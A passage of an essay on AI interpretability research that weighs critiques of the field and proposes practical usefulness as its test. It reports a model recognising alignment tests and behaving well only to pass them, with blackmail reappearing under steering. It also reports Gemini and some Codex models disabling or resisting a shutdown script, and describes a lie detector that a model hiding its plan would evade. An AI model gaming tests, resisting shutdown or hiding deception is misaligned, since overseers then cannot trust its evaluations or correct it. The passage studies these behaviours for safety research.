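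This comparison favours the new method, because Gao's team trained its models to be easy to interpret and GPT-2's developers did not. Most neurons in the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes to extend the approach to existing models, and admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of.

The main reply is that nobody could understand a large model fully, because a person can't keep all of its details in mind. Even to be certain about one question, such as whether the model would ever lie about its test results, she would have to show that nothing anywhere in the model could overturn her answer, which requires the details again. If she settles for being fairly confident, her aim is not very different from DeepMind's. This is a good objection to the goal of full understanding, but it doesn't affect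 Gao's point about repairs, because even partial knowledge of why a method works can help people predict when it will fail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole approach is a mistake. Their best argument is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can easily use might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller. Short explanations also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They compare this to meteorology, where nobody predicts the weather by following every molecule.

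However, a method can be much easier to describe than the information it uses. You can explain in a minute how to look something up in an encyclopedia, but you still need the encyclopedia. Similarly, the one-line formula for clock addition describes a trained network well.

Language is much more complicated than addition, and a language model may rely on many small rules that have no short description. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks researchers have made little progress on the messy rules. The argument from size is therefore a good reason to expect incomplete explanations, but we can't use it to estimate how incomplete they will be.

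Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that interpretability has produced almost no returns. They cite, for example, a 2023 study of Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding the components for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control models. The clearest practical success since they wrote used a method of this kind, which supports their preference but makes their verdict on the field's returns too harsh.

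### Practical use as a test of understanding

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers therefore calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's long effort to reverse-engineer models was useless here.

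The experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%. The 8% is harder to interpret, because the vector might have directly made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. With those vectors, the model may still have recognised the test without saying so, or the vector that did increase blackmail may have changed something besides the model's awareness of the test. Researchers would need to know more about what each vector does inside the model to decide between these explanations.

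Researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour without examining a model's internals. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after this change, so the explanation may not apply to every model. The method also depends on readable reasoning, and Lindsey worries that models' reasoning is becoming less useful for this purpose.

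Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose making practical use a standard test for the field. They call a finding actionable if it leads people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't have, for some purpose outside interpretability. They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that a fix for one behaviour doesn't change others. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them for not being actionable enough.

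They also argue that practical use helps show whether a finding is true. If a pattern is only an artefact of the analysis, acting on it will probably not work. One of their examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. This is good evidence that the concepts were real, because grandmasters who had never seen the program's activations could use them.

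But a finding can be useful even if the theory around it is partly wrong. According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, by identifying a mechanism for in-context learning that earlier models of Mamba's type lacked. The discovery was useful even though the most ambitious version of the idea was probably false, as the experiments on function vector heads suggest. An explanation can also be accurate but have no practical use, as with clock addition.

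A tool can work without a correct theory when people can check its results and have tested it in conditions similar to those in which they use it. Sailors can find their position with tables that treat the stars as points on a sphere around the earth, because they can check the answer when they reach land. Similarly, someone who steers a chatbot to be more polite can read its replies to see whether the steering worked.

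This kind of check is impossible when the tool is the only evidence. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they write that they should lie. It could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that gives honest-looking answers and deceives people without writing down its plan. To trust the detector there, people would need to know what signal it responds to inside the model and why a model that lies would have to produce that signal.
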